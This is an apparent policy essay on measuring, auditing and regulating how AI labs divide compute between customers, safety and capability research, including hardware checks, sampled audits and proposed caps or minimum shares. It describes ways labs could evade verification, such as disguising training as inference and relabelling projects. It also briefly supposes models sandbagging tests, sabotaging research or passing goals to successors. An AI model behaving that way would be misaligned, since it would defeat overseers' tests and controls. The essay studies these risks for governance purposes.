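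Measuring ability requires other evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pre-training loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each lab would commit not to cross certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve science problems.

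A compute report could partly make up for this. If a lab's pre-training loss stayed the same while its compute for reinforcement learning tripled, outsiders would have good reason to test its models again, though they would need the tests to find out what the models could do.

The quality of safety research is even harder to infer from compute. The hypothetical lab could use its 8 units to repeat tests that its models already pass, or to find out whether a new method of supervision works at full scale. Readers need to know which projects the lab ran and what it found.

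A steady split may also give false reassurance. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures would show automation only after it had happened, and that progress could depend on a single task that AI cannot yet do. For example, AI might do nearly all of a lab's research while people still chose its direction. If AI then began choosing the direction as well, progress could speed up dramatically even though staff use of models rose only from, say, 16 to 17 per cent of compute. A sharp rise in internal use would be a good reason to investigate a lab, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

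### What a useful report needs

A lab should publish categories narrow enough for readers to regroup. Readers could then calculate the research share using their own definition of research if the lab gave separate figures for paying customers, free users, research agents, other staff use, experiments and data generation, large training runs, and safety research. Monitoring and the classifiers that check for misuse need their own figure too, because a lab could otherwise count them under either customers or safety.

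"Large training runs" is a better category than "final training runs" for frequent reports, because a lab may not know until months later whether it will release the model it is training. If labs classified runs by size, they would not have to correct old reports whenever they cancelled a release.

The lab also has to explain which chips its total includes. Rented chips belong in the total of the lab that rents them, as in Epoch AI's estimates. It is less clear whether to count chips that cloud companies use to sell a lab's models. If cloud companies used another 20 units to serve the hypothetical lab's models in the first year, including them would lower the safety share from 6 to 5 per cent and raise outside users' share from 42 to 52 per cent.

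Idle chips need a separate line in the report. Dean and Larsen put them at 7 per cent in their example, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. If 7 of the hypothetical lab's 35 units for experiments and data generation were reserved but idle, this work would account for 30 per cent of the compute in use, even though 35 per cent of the total was reserved for it.

The unit of measurement can change the results even more. Suppose the hypothetical lab's final training runs achieve 25 per cent utilisation, and its experiments and data generation achieve 10 per cent. Final training would take 20 per cent of the combined chip time but perform 39 per cent of the operations. Chan and colleagues propose counting operations, whereas Dean and Larsen count chip-hours and convert different chips to a common unit. Chip-hours are better for showing how uses compete, since a chip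 working inefficiently on one job is still unavailable for another. The lab would have to publish its conversion rates, because a change in them could look like a change in priorities.

Every report should cover the same length of time, with no gaps between reports, so that a lab can't choose a flattering week. Suppose the hypothetical lab used 25 units each quarter and did all its final training in one quarter of the first year. Final training would then take 36 per cent of its compute in that quarter and none in the others. To compare labs, readers would therefore need a running total for the past year as well as frequent reports.

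Finally, the lab must explain how it treats work that makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count all of it as capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts can apply consistently, and that would still slow progress if labs tried to relabel their work. They note that counting everything a lab does as capability research would meet both requirements but give labs no credit for moving chips to safety or customers.

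A cautious definition suits a limit on capability research, but it can understate safety work, as Anthropic's figure may do. A separate line for mixed work would let readers calculate the safety share with and without it. Labs would have to draw two boundaries instead of one, but they would no longer have to classify every project as either safety or capability research.

Dean and Larsen also want each report to explain its methods and estimate its error rate. Without that estimate, readers could easily overinterpret small changes. If the safety share could be wrong by 3 percentage points either way, a reported fall from 6 to 4 per cent might not reflect a real fall.

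## Can a reported split be checked?

Outsiders could check some parts of a reported split far more reliably than others. They could check a lab's total compute against contracts, invoices and electricity bills. Training and inference use chips in different ways, and recent experiments distinguish them well, at least on a small scale. But sometimes no instrument can distinguish safety research from capability research, so checking that part of the split depends on people who can read and understand the work.

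### Who could check, and what they could see

| Checker | Total compute | Research or customers | Safety or capability research | Main cost to privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | Yes, in dollars | Partly, from the accounts | No | Small, since they already see the accounts |
| Cloud providers | Yes, for chips they rent out | Partly, from usage patterns | No | The provider may be a rival |
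| Evaluators inside the lab | Yes | Yes | Partly | Outsiders see trade secrets |
| Government inspectors | Yes | Yes | Partly | The state holds trade secrets |
| Employees | Rarely | Partly | Often, for their own projects | Unrelated secrets may leak |

Financial auditors compare a company's reported spending with its contracts and payments. With those records, they could measure OpenAI's fleet much more precisely than Epoch AI can from outside. They also have a reason to check how a lab assigns compute costs to paying customers, because the lab's gross margin depends on it. They have no similar reason to check the cost of safety research, which accounting rules don't separate from other research. A lab could pay an audit firm to review its whole compute split, but the firm would need AI researchers to judge the research categories.

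Evaluators inside a lab can see more, but the lab decides what to show them and may control what they publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anyone who audits a compute split would need at least that right, because otherwise a lab could remove the most important figures without readers knowing.

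A law could give government inspectors access without the lab's consent. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier labs, where they could follow major research projects and the internal use of models. But a government office that collected several labs' secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

Employees know things that outsiders can't observe, such as why a team ran an experiment. Much of what the public knows about compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team came from anonymous insiders. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Fist and colleagues note that this protection could cover disclosures about automated research if an employee reasonably believes that the research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. A misleading percentage in a voluntary report might do neither. If a law required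 the report, a false figure would violate that law, and an employee who disclosed it would have a stronger claim to protection.

### Counting the total

Cloud providers, which rent out data-centre capacity, have the best independent record of how much compute a lab uses. Heim, Fist and colleagues call measuring this total "compute accounting" in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). In the simplest version, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate.

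A split reported in chip-hours is easier to check than one reported in operations. If a lab rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days, its bills will show 216 million chip-hours, and Heim and colleagues consider billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The number of operations is less certain. The chips could perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers at full theoretical speed, but would perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 25 per cent utilisation. The provider could narrow the range by reading counters on the chips or measuring their power use, though power use does not rise in proportion to the work done.

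Labs often rent computing power from several providers, each of which sees only part of the total. Anthropic buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so an auditor would have to add up four sets of records. Having each provider report to the auditor would be safer than having them share records with each other, because Google and SpaceX also develop frontier models, and a detailed history of Anthropic's usage would help them compete with it.

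This check fails when a lab owns its data centres, because the provider and the customer are then the same company. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes or rules like those financial regulators apply to corporations that run their own banks.

A checker also has to be sure that the lab has no other chips. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to look for undeclared foreign data centres with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. An American lab would have more trouble hiding a large site, since it would also have to hide the cost from its financial auditors.

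### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, they expected a frontier run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange results with each other in characteristic patterns but communicate little with outside networks. When a lab serves customers, the load varies with demand, and requests and answers pass in and out of the data centre.

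Interviews with six commercial providers suggested that many already collected such data to improve their services. In the process Heim and colleagues propose, the customer declares the purpose of a large job, an automatic classifier checks the declaration against the usage pattern, and the provider investigates doubtful cases. The provider doesn't directly see the content of the work, though usage patterns could still reveal some details of the customer's data.

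The evidence for such classifiers was thin in 2024. Some had reached 95 per cent accuracy on a set of more than 3,000 jobs, but they were recognising different designs of AI model. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of machine. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. They also expected usage patterns to change as labs adopted new hardware and training methods.

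Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this more directly in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and running 17 open-weight models, and doing 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have.

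An error rate of 3 per cent would do little harm to a reported split. Suppose training takes 30 per cent of a lab's chip time and the software mislabels 3 per cent of each kind of work. The reported figure for training would be 31.2 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. The same error rate would make a ban on training much harder to enforce. If a lab had promised to do no training, but one recording in every thousand showed training, the software would raise 97 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones in 100,000 recordings.

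Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested their detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, and it might not work against a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a lab using them would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to do the same training.

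The models in this experiment had at most 21 billion parameters, and one chip is very different from a data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from its regular rhythm in the power use of a whole site, where one large job runs alongside many smaller ones. The paper uses power records generated by a mathematical model, so the detector still needs to be tested on a real data centre.

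*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead compares a chip's current with the work its operator has declared. Its test recordings include training hidden inside declared customer work. This approach suits a reported split, since the lab has already declared what its chips were doing. But the checker needs reliable recordings of the declared work to compare against, and a lab could defeat the check by supplying misleading ones.

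Numerical precision is a less useful signal for telling training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference. Watching for changes to a model's parameters in the chip's memory would be more direct, and according to the same report, this could be feasible within three years.

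Even a perfect test for training would not separate research from customers, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both use a great deal of inference for research. A model writing practice problems for its successor probably uses power in much the same way as one answering customers. Network traffic would help, since answers to customers leave the data centre while synthetic data can stay inside. Sales records would help too. If customers' bills account for 20 units of inference and the lab reports 30 for customers, it has to explain the other 10. If free users account for them, the lab's usage logs should show it.

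### Why safety research is the hardest to verify

Suppose a lab trains two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for following users' intentions and the other for solving difficult problems. Both runs could use the same number of chips for the same time, and nobody could tell them apart with a power meter. Fist and colleagues consider a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make models better aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. They write that such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle".

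An auditor who read the code could tell those two runs apart because their rewards differ. The code helps less when one experiment serves both purposes. A better way for weak models to supervise stronger ones, for example, could help people control advanced systems and also help a lab train them on harder tasks. Which use matters more depends on what the lab does with the result, perhaps months later. The auditor has to rely largely on the lab to explain why it approved the experiment, which alternatives it rejected and who is waiting for the answer.

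The problem gets worse once the figure has consequences. If a higher safety share improves a lab's reputation, or a rule limits capability research, managers benefit from describing borderline projects as safety work. A team might do the same to get chips sooner. They can do this without lying, because many of these projects fit both labels. Labs may therefore report their figures more candidly before any rule depends on them.

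An auditor can more easily test whether a lab followed a written rule than whether its intentions were good. Under one such rule, training any model that the lab later sells could count as capability research. An auditor could check the lab's compliance by comparing its job records with its products. The rule would misclassify some safety work, but it would do so consistently.

### Labels, samples and publication

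A lab could require researchers to label every job with its project, model and category when they submit it. These labels are more trustworthy than ones added at the end of the quarter, when the lab can see what its totals will be.

Auditors could then check a random sample. Suppose they choose projects in proportion to their compute, from everything the lab reports as something other than capability research. If a share p of that compute has the wrong label, the chance that a sample of n projects includes at least one mislabelled project is:

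1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Dean and Larsen want each two-week report to describe about 30 such projects. The table shows the chance of catching at least one wrong label in a single report:

| Compute with the wrong label | If auditors recognise every case | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |

Over a year, 26 reports would cover 780 projects. Auditors would be almost certain to find at least one wrong label, even if only 1 per cent of the compute was mislabelled and they recognised only half the cases they saw. Fist and colleagues compare spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating although inspectors don't examine every receipt. But sampling does not help with a type of project that auditors never recognise as mislabelled, however many they see.

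Sampled audits would expose hundreds of unreleased projects to outsiders each year. A lab could reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on its premises and publish only their estimate of the error rate. Readers would then have to trust the auditors' judgement on borderline cases.

If labs published everything they count as safety research, many more people could judge whether each project deserved the label. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified published work by title alone, but specialists could read the papers themselves. But papers often don't show how much compute a project used, and failed experiments may never result in a paper. Some safety research also describes ways to defeat a model's safeguards, so labs would have to delay or withhold parts of it.

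### How mature is hardware verification?

Hardware could let outsiders check a lab's claims without reading its research. Fist and colleagues describe four approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre meters | Devices record power use or similar signals to identify the type of work | Operators may tamper with them or disguise the work |
| Secure chips | A chip reports facts about the code it runs without revealing the code | Current chips can do this only in a limited way |
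| Spot checks on computation | An automatic system reruns a small part of the work and compares the results | The lab must keep sensitive records |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads secret material and reports only its conclusion | The lab might trick the inspector |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests metering use on the chip itself by counting clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's operation. This would be convenient, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator who controls the software can fake such readings or replay old ones. They prefer an external sensor owned by the auditor, which requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

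External sensors carry their own security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and to reconstruct users' text. However, their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. A sensor that measures less often would probably reveal less, so labs might be more willing to accept it.

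Spot checks could use the "training transcripts" that Yonadav Shavit described in 2023. The lab saves snapshots of a model's parameters during training, and a checker reruns a short stretch of training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next. Rivals and foreign spies would want to steal the snapshots, which are copies of an unfinished model, so the check would have to run on a secure machine.

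None of this technology is mature. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide worked on AI verification, and that most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. They think identifying the type of computing work from power use and similar data may be easy if nobody tries to hide it, so they want research to focus on resisting deception.

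One proposal is for an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. It would set targets, fund technical teams and coordinate the building of a data centre whose use outsiders could verify. It would also run competitions in which teams tried to break mock agreements without getting caught. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The industry could afford that, since OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 averages about $137 million a day.

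American regulators may not need to wait for the new hardware. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action might make domestic rules enforceable today. The hardware matters most for agreements between countries that don't trust each other's courts or auditors.

### Keeping up with compute growth

Checks have to get faster as labs add chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause capability research while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it catches up with the leader in 12 months. If it waits two years, it has many more chips and catches up in 5.74 months, which gives the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

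In Gan's model, the least monitoring that deters cheating is:

m = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

Here m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would discover cheating, and w is the number of months available to respond. C, T and R are a country's payoffs from cooperating, from cheating successfully and from an open race. Gan sets them at 2.5, 3.2 and 1. With 12 months to respond, m is 0.032, which gives a 32 per cent chance of discovering the cheating in time. In the model, that is enough to deter cheating, because a country loses 1.5 if it is discovered and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

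With 5.74 months to respond, m has to be 0.067, about twice as high. Neither country in the example will pay for more than 0.056, so the agreement stops being workable after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree if it cost twice as much. Gan chose these values for illustration and left out the security risk of letting a rival inspect data centres.

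Gan also finds that the agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify it. This would help only if checking the safety research added less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. That limit may be hard to meet, because inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from the capability research that the agreement forbids.

Growth also makes small errors in a single lab's report more serious. An error of 2 percentage points in OpenAI's split at the end of 2025 would have amounted to about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If the fleet quadrupled in a year, the same error would amount to about 139,000, more than twice the number of chips Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5.

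## Should labs be required to give minimum shares to customers or safety?

Once outsiders can check how a lab divides its compute, a government could regulate that split. The AI Futures Project has proposed that labs use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The group roughly estimates that a similar rule would delay the most dangerous stage of AI development by about a year. Auditors could enforce minimum shares more easily than limits on risk. But most of the extra time would come before the dangerous stage begins, and the US government may lack the legal power to impose the rule.

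### The August 2026 proposal

Lifland and colleagues set out four options a week after lab employees published Pacing the Frontier:

- a pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research
- a rule that labs may use only older models to help with AI research
- a ceiling on the risk that each lab creates

A government would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation. It would then choose either minimum shares or the older-model rule, and work towards the risk ceiling, which needs the most preparation.

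The pause is an extreme minimum share, because a lab would have to use all its compute for external inference and would have no chips left for training. It could still stockpile training data before the pause, and its staff could find more efficient ways to run models, so Lifland and colleagues treat the pause as a stopgap.

Minimum shares would let training resume on a small scale. At least 70 per cent of compute would go to external inference and at least 25 per cent to safety research. Capability research would get the other 5 per cent, which would have to cover training, experiments and running AI researchers. The earlier hypothetical lab with 100 units of compute would change as follows:

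| Use | Units before | Units under the minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers and free users | 42 | 70 |
| Safety research | 6 | 25 |
| Everything else | 52 | 5 |

The change would be drastic for a real lab too. Paying customers had at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has unmet demand, but to reach 70 per cent it would probably have to cut prices or offer far more free use.

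The rule also needs restrictions on data from customers, because a lab could disguise research as serving customers. An outside company could use the lab's model to generate practice problems, grade the answers and sell the results back. The lab would record the inference as serving a customer, even though it had produced training data. Lifland and colleagues would ban labs from buying AI-generated data from outside, or training on customers' conversations or any other data saved from external inference.

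Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check the compute figures and whether labs were following the data rules. Lifland and colleagues think interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if penalties were harsh enough.

### Why labs would have to publish the safety research

Auditors often cannot tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues propose checking whether a lab has published the work. A lab could still use its safety compute to look for a better training method, but it would pay the full cost and have to share the result with every competitor. It would do better to use its 5 per cent for that search, because it could then keep the result private. Labs could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

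This incentive depends on labs publishing promptly. If a lab could use a discovery for three months before rivals read about it, the lab might still benefit from using its safety compute for capability research.

If labs had to publish everything, though, they might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would then learn less from the experiments about the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues suggest a compromise in which labs would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was published.

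Nobody has tried requiring a minimum share for safety, so it would start at about 5 per cent of a lab's computing power. That is low enough to be tolerable even if labs effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The same failure with a 25 per cent minimum would be much worse, because a lab allowed 5 per cent for capability research could end up using 30 per cent, six times its allowance. The minimum would rise only after the rules had produced safety progress without much capability progress.

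A 5 per cent minimum might change little at Anthropic. If research takes 70 per cent of the company's compute, the 6 per cent of research compute reported for safety is about 4 per cent of the total. Reaching 25 per cent would take about six times as much safety compute, and Anthropic might not have enough good projects or people to use it well. Lifland and colleagues want governments and labs to test a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now, partly to work out the publication rules.

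Another option is a confidential audit instead of publication. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much its findings could improve the lab's own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for that benefit. This would protect trade secrets, but it would bring back the judgements about research that publication was meant to avoid.

### How much time would it buy?

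Lifland and colleagues simulated the minimum shares with the AI Futures Model, their group's model of AI progress. They assumed the rule starts when labs reach Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Team members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. In the simulation, labs use their full 5 per cent for capability research, and the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, so the result is the same as if capability research had 10 per cent and customers had 90. How much the rule delays AI progress depends on which team member's median assumptions the model uses, but most of the delay comes at relatively low levels of capability.

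In November, Dean and Larsen, from the same group, proposed a cap on capability research instead of minimum shares. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to arrange something more durable. A cap leaves the lab more choice than minimum shares would. In their example of a slowdown, customers get 51 per cent, while misuse classifiers and research unrelated to capabilities get 11 per cent each.

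A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In the example, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute before the slowdown, so a 15 per cent cap would divide its compute by 4.4. If a lab's total compute quadruples every year, capability research would regain its old amount after about 13 months:

ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(4) = 1.07 years

This ignores AI's growing contribution to research, which Dean and Larsen's estimate has to take into account, so the agreement may be partly luck. But it shows why a fixed share has a limited effect. The cap reduces capability compute once, and that compute then grows as fast as the rest of the lab's fleet.

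*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how a lasting reduction in compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. IFP cites data showing that time horizons double about every seven months, so they would then double about every fourteen. If total compute quadrupled each year, a government using a cap to get that effect would have to halve the cap every year, from 15 per cent to 7.5 and then 3.75.

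### Incentives after a threshold, or a third of research budgets

IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each, rather than require fixed shares. The government would then encourage any lab that crossed a threshold to move compute and staff to diffusion or to safety work, which could mean making the models themselves safer or helping society withstand their misuse.

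Both plans wait for AI to reach a certain level. Lifland and colleagues are confident about aggressive pacing only from roughly Automated Coder onwards, and they disagree among themselves about starting sooner. The more important difference between the plans is that IFP prefers incentives to compulsory percentages, and AI could still improve much faster under its plan than it does today.

A threshold could also make agreement easier, because someone who doubts that AI will ever greatly speed up its own development can accept a rule that takes effect only if it does. But IFP leaves open which activities to restrict, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how long officials would have to decide. They might have very little time, since Anthropic's July 2026 models already existed when METR thought they might have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

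*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This is an appeal rather than a draft law, and it concerns spending, so salaries would count as well as chips.

The hypothetical lab has a research budget of $6.25 billion, of which $5 billion is for compute. It spends $600 million of the compute budget on safety and, if safety staff cost the same as other staff, $125 million of the rest, which together make up 12 per cent of the research budget. The lab would have to nearly triple its safety spending to reach a third.

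The AI Futures Project's 25 per cent is more demanding here than a third, because it is a share of all compute, including what customers use. Safety research would get 25 (83 per cent) of the 30 units that the lab could keep from customers.

| Proposal | Shares | When it would apply | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | At Automated Coder, after earlier trials | Yes |
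| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% of compute for capability research | From January 2027 in their estimate | By commitment or by law |
| IFP | None fixed | After research crosses a severe-risk threshold | No, through incentives |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | From 2024 | No |

### Time gained too early

Suppose AI development would pass through three stages lasting 12, 6 and 2 months, and a rule requiring a fixed share makes each stage take 50% longer. The rule adds six months to the first stage but only one month to the last. Lifland and colleagues accept this criticism of their own proposal. They think the last stage carries the most risk, and that time is more useful then because more capable AI can help with safety research and government.

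Lifland and colleagues propose changing the minimum shares as AI improves. Government testers or outside evaluators would measure labs' best models, including unreleased ones, on a common scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The testers would keep some tests private so that labs could not train for them. If progress were too fast, the government would raise the minimums. A lab might teach its models to do badly on the tests, but Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to catch this by training the models on the tested tasks and checking the lab's records.

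They also see some benefits in starting early. Officials would gain experience, and tightening an existing rule might be easier than introducing a new one. A government that planned to wait for Automated Coder might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached that milestone until AI had also passed later, more dangerous ones.

Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed share. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of each unit of compute by about 3.5 a year. At that rate, 5 per cent of a lab's compute would do as much after a year as 17.5 per cent did before. But the rule would also slow algorithmic progress, because labs need compute for experiments. By Redwood Research's formula, cutting capability compute from 52 units to an effective 10 would roughly halve the pace if research labour stayed the same.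 After a year, the 5 per cent would then do as much as about 9 per cent did before, not counting growth in the number of chips.

### Errors and newcomers

A very small allowance for capability research is also hard to check. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic reporting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if labs tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of total compute, a lab with a 5 per cent allowance could secretly use 11 per cent, more than double its allowance. A lab with a 15 per cent allowance could use 21 per cent, which is two fifths more than allowed.

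Minimum shares would also favour labs that already have many customers. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research. If customers had to receive 70 per cent of compute and capability research could use at most 5 per cent, that inference spending would have permitted about $640,000 of capability research, and a new lab with no product could do none. Regulators could exempt labs well behind the frontier, and Dean and Larsen discuss limiting the rules to frontier companies. Regulators would then have to decide when a fast-growing newcomer became a frontier company.

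### Would foreign labs overtake?

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and josefely (2026) argues from game theory in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country does not work. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but they estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because Chinese labs depend on American models and algorithms. They hope China would follow with rules of its own. If it did not and came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

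That margin is roughly as long as the delay that Dean and Larsen expect from a 15 per cent cap. Slowing down would use it up more slowly than stopping would, but the plan still depends on American officials noticing in time that China was close, and China might keep its best models secret. American labs would still have their chips and could quickly return them to research, so ending the rule could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

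Lifland and colleagues also argue that racing may not preserve the lead, because American labs cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. China could steal a highly capable model soon after an American lab built it. If labs used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might end up further ahead when it mattered most, but neither minimum share requires labs to improve their security.

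### Could the US government impose the shares?

Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could already make labs slow down with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, pointing out that no federal statute explicitly mentions how companies divide their compute. The government would therefore have to rely on broader powers, and the commenter considered two.

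The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict certain transactions in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges may be sceptical of another new use of it. The government used the Defense Production Act to collect information from frontier labs in 2024, but the reader argued that a law meant to increase production is a poor basis for limiting what data centres do.

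Even if a suitable statute already existed, an agency would normally take 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and a court could then suspend it. If Congress had to pass a new law first, the reader expected the process to take four to six years. Automated Coder could arrive well before that.

Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. The estimate of four to six years does look too pessimistic for a crisis. But a compute rule needs detailed definitions and trained auditors, which Congress cannot create as quickly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which reformed corporate accounting, passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed.

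Two of the bills described earlier, the SAFE AI Act and New York's RAISE Act 2.0, would supply some of the missing authority, but both are better suited to capping capability research than to requiring labs to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think state rules or agreements between labs might also work for some of their options.

The law would also have to guarantee auditors' access, so that, like bank examiners, they would not need permission from the company they examine. METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, and another reader noted that a lab could withdraw such access just when an audit began to constrain its training.

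These problems are a reason to work out the details before an emergency. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. IFP similarly worries about hasty measures such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would slow research but also deprive customers of compute.

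### Using older models for research

Instead of minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest letting labs use AI models in their research only some time after the models finish training, perhaps nine months. Under a nine-month rule, Anthropic's researchers could have used Mythos Preview in December 2026, because it existed by March, but no later models. If staff reports of a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview and a total gain of about twelvefold with later models are roughly right, the rule would cut the researchers' effective labour by two thirds.

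This rule would slow progress less than minimum shares would when AI capabilities are low, and more when they are high. A nine-month-old model is only somewhat behind the newest one when progress is slow, but far behind during an intelligence explosion. People who doubt that an explosion will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress only a little. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and the public would probably get new models before the labs' researchers did.

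Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but exemptions would give labs another way to disguise capability research. One reader worried that labs would build ever stronger models without learning from real use whether they were safe. The same reader doubted that regulators could define when training ends. For example, a lab might add a small round of training to an old model and claim that the model's age had not changed.

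### Limiting risk directly

Compute is only a rough measure of danger, so Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk. Several independent assessors would get the same access as employees at each lab and estimate the chance that its work over a set period ahead would cause a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the lab to keep that average below a set level.

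For illustration, they assume that going at full speed from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that regulation could lower the risk to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier labs, that allows each one a risk of about 1 per cent a month:

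1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

If the process took 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60 per cent, so a government that slowed AI down would also have to lower the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues call even 1 per cent enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A risk ceiling could encourage precautions that a minimum compute share would not. A lab that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could lower its risk by withdrawing that model. Under a minimum compute share, the lab could keep using the model as long as it met the required percentages. A ceiling would also give labs a reason to choose algorithms that are less efficient but easier to monitor.

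Nobody knows how to measure these risks accurately. Labs would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Minimum compute shares would apply equally to every frontier lab, and auditors could more easily prove that a lab or an official had broken the rules. The ceiling might also lead labs to neglect safety research that produces results only after several years.

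### Limiting what models can do

OpenAI has proposed limiting capability itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked labs on 30 November to agree on such limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding".

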